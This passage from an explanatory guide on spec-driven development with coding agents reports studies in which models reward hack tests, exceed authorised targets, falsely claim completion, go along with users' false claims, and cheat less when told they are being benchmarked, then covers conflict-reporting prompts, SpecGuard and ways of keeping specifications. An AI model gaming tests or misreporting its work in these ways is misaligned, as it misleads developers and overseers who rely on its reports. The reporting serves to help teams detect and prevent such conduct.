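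| Anthropic's problems, with prompt | Claude Mythos Preview | 20% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4% on one test and 45% on another, so a single rate is a poor guide to how a model will behave on a team's own project. The prompt could also account for much of the difference between models, since GPT-5's rate on the puzzles ranged from 1% to 92% depending on the wording. In *ALEval*, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 admitted to reward hacking every time when asked directly, so asking the agent whether it worked around any test may reveal a good deal and takes little effort.

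OpenAI and Anthropic both report improvement in their latest models, though on different tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases when a task was difficult or impossible, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the model as less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that also found far less cheating by both companies' newest models.

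Some of the improvement may depend on whether a model recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with an obvious shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it gives teams a reason to plan for conflicts even with a model that scores well.

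### Getting the agent to report a conflict

The instructions for the refund task could include:

> This request takes precedence over the tests, and the tests take precedence over the existing code. If the request doesn't cover something, follow the tests. If a test contradicts the request, don't change the test or write code to get around it. Stop and tell me which test it is, which sentence it contradicts, and what result each requires. Reporting the conflict counts as finishing the task.

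The order of precedence determines what the agent may do before anyone replies, but not which statement of intent is correct. The old test may reflect a legal limit that the person who wrote the prose had forgotten, in which case the prose should change.

The last sentence gives the agent a way to finish without passing the tests. The surrounding software has to allow that too. A script that restarts the agent until every test passes recreates the pressure in Zhong and colleagues' experiment.

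A person's statement can also contradict the project's documents. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), a simulated user insisted on something that the repository's documentation showed to be false. Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash went along every time without mentioning the contradiction, while Claude Code and Kimi K3 never did so in six replies each. A person using one of the more compliant agents should ask it to check the request against the documentation before starting work.

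A team can also look for conflicts between the prose and the tests before the coding agent runs. Biyani and Dvijotham's tool SpecGuard has one agent turn the prose into a Lean specification without seeing the tests, while another translates the tests into Lean. A third agent connects the two translations, and Lean checks whether the specification fails one of the tests. For the refund rule, the specification would allow a refund on day 20 and the old test would require a refusal, so no program could satisfy both.

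| Verdict on conflicted repository tasks | SpecGuard | Model reading the request and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| No conflict | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |

Both methods used GPT-5.6 Sol. SpecGuard found slightly fewer conflicts, but it wrongly cleared far fewer tasks because it returned "inconclusive" when it could not determine whether there was a conflict. It raised false alarms on 6.0% of unaltered tasks, compared with 2.3% for the model that read them. Of 22 real conflicts from GitHub projects, SpecGuard found nine, missed one and returned "inconclusive" for twelve.

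A proof of conflict still depends on faithful translations, and a manual audit judged 52 of 60 faithful. SpecGuard also treats the prose as correct, so it can't identify which document to change. In 51 of the 349 repository tasks, the altered test covered behaviour that the prose never mentioned. An agent can't detect a contradiction in those tasks, so the tests need an owner who reviews them when the requirements change.

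### Three ways of keeping a specification

The old refund test caused trouble because nobody had updated it. Böckeler distinguishes three ways in which teams treat a specification once the code exists, and Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, defines them as follows:

- *Spec-first*: the team writes the specification before the code and may discard it afterwards or let it go out of date.
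- *Spec-anchored*: the team keeps the specification alongside the code and changes both whenever the behaviour changes.
- *Spec-as-source*: people edit only the specification, and a tool regenerates the code from it.

Spec-first suits the report script, because maintaining a document for a program that runs once would be wasted work. The refund rule should be spec-anchored. Whoever changes the 30-day period should update the prose, the tests and the contract in the same commit, and the tests should run on every commit so that any mismatch with the code shows up immediately. When the code and the specification disagree, Piskala advises fixing the code if the specification is still right and revising the specification if it is not. The tests won't reveal that the prose is out of date, so a person has to check it.

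Spec-as-source already works in some fields. Engineers at car manufacturers build control algorithms as diagrams in Simulink, and a generator turns them into C code that nobody edits by hand. A conventional generator follows fixed rules, but a language model may write a different program each time from the same specification. Böckeler found this with Tessl, a tool that marks its code files as generated and not to be edited. Böckeler got more repeatable results by making the specification more precise, which took several rounds of rewriting.

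Piskala writes that regeneration keeps code and specification aligned by construction. With a language model, that holds only if each new program follows the specification. Even then, behaviour that the specification leaves open can change between versions. If nobody specified the order of the shared elements, one version may preserve the order of the first list and the next may not, which would break any program that relies on that order. A team that regenerates its code therefore needs a stable set of tests more than a team that edits its code by hand does.

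Böckeler also compares spec-as-source with model-driven development, an earlier attempt to generate business software from diagrams or specialised languages. It never became popular for such software because it took too much work and was too restrictive. Language models remove some of that work, but tools can check much less of a prose specification for errors than of one written in a formal modelling language. Böckeler fears that the new approach could combine the inflexibility of the old one with the unpredictability of language models.

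A team should also shorten any specification it keeps. O'Reilly recommends deleting design prose once the code and tests express the same thing, but keeping business reasons, things the software should not do, safety limits and agreements with other systems. Otherwise an old plan may describe classes that no longer exist, and an agent may try to follow both the plan and the code. For the refund rule, the team can delete the agent's design document and task list after the release. It should keep the reason for the 30 days and the policy on hardship, because nobody could reconstruct them from the code.

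### The dispute over how much to specify

Thoughtworks describes two camps among software teams. One relies on the growing ability of coding agents and gives them little structure, and the other prefers fixed workflows and detailed specifications.

The argument for detailed requests is that short ones only postpone the work. Piskala's example, "Add photo sharing to my app", leaves the agent to guess the file formats, the size limits and who may delete a photo. O'Reilly adds that a person who starts with a short request has to inspect each result, work out what is missing and ask again, whereas a test repeats the same check without further effort.

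On the other side, Haldar's reply to Dijkstra, that people find out what is correct sooner from a working program, applies here too. Böckeler argues that small steps have been the best way to stay in control of software, and doubts that they are compatible with a long specification at the start. Each attempt also takes little effort with a strong agent, and the comparison above shows why better agents should reduce the amount of specification worth writing.

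The sharpest complaint about long agent-generated documents is that they move the reviewer's work instead of reducing it. Böckeler tried Spec Kit, found its files repetitive and tedious, and would rather have reviewed code. Ordinary work with an agent could probably have produced the whole feature in the time it took to run the tool and read its output. Some teams at Thoughtworks changed the templates to produce fewer files.

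The evidence doesn't settle the dispute. O'Reilly offers an argument without measurements, and Böckeler's account is one experienced developer's trial of tools from 2025. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduces a benchmark of whether maintainers would accept an agent's changes. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, writes that models still struggle to infer what users want and to respect unstated constraints. This difficulty weakens the case for very short requests, but the score also covers correctness and design, and the benchmark doesn't compare short requests with long ones. A useful experiment would give both kinds of request to similar teams and count all their hours, including time spent reading documents and repairing mistakes.

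Until then, the two camps may be right about different kinds of work. Quick iteration works when mistakes are easy to see and undo, as with the layout of a web page. It works badly when a mistake is hard to notice, such as a refund that pays out twice only when two requests coincide, because the first version would look finished. O'Reilly similarly recommends more specification for predictable work such as data conversion, and for chains of agents where each builds on the previous one's output. For exploratory work, it recommends setting limits and leaving the result open.

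Much of the complaint about long documents is about their length, not the number of decisions in them. Strong models gain little from elaborate formatting, so the agent doesn't need most of the pages. A person can ask it to draft the shortest specification that another agent could safely follow, and to list separately every decision the request didn't contain. For the refund rule, that list might have only three entries: the 30 days start at delivery, a partial refund doesn't extend them, and a repeated request returns the first result. The person can read these carefully in a minute and correct any that are wrong.
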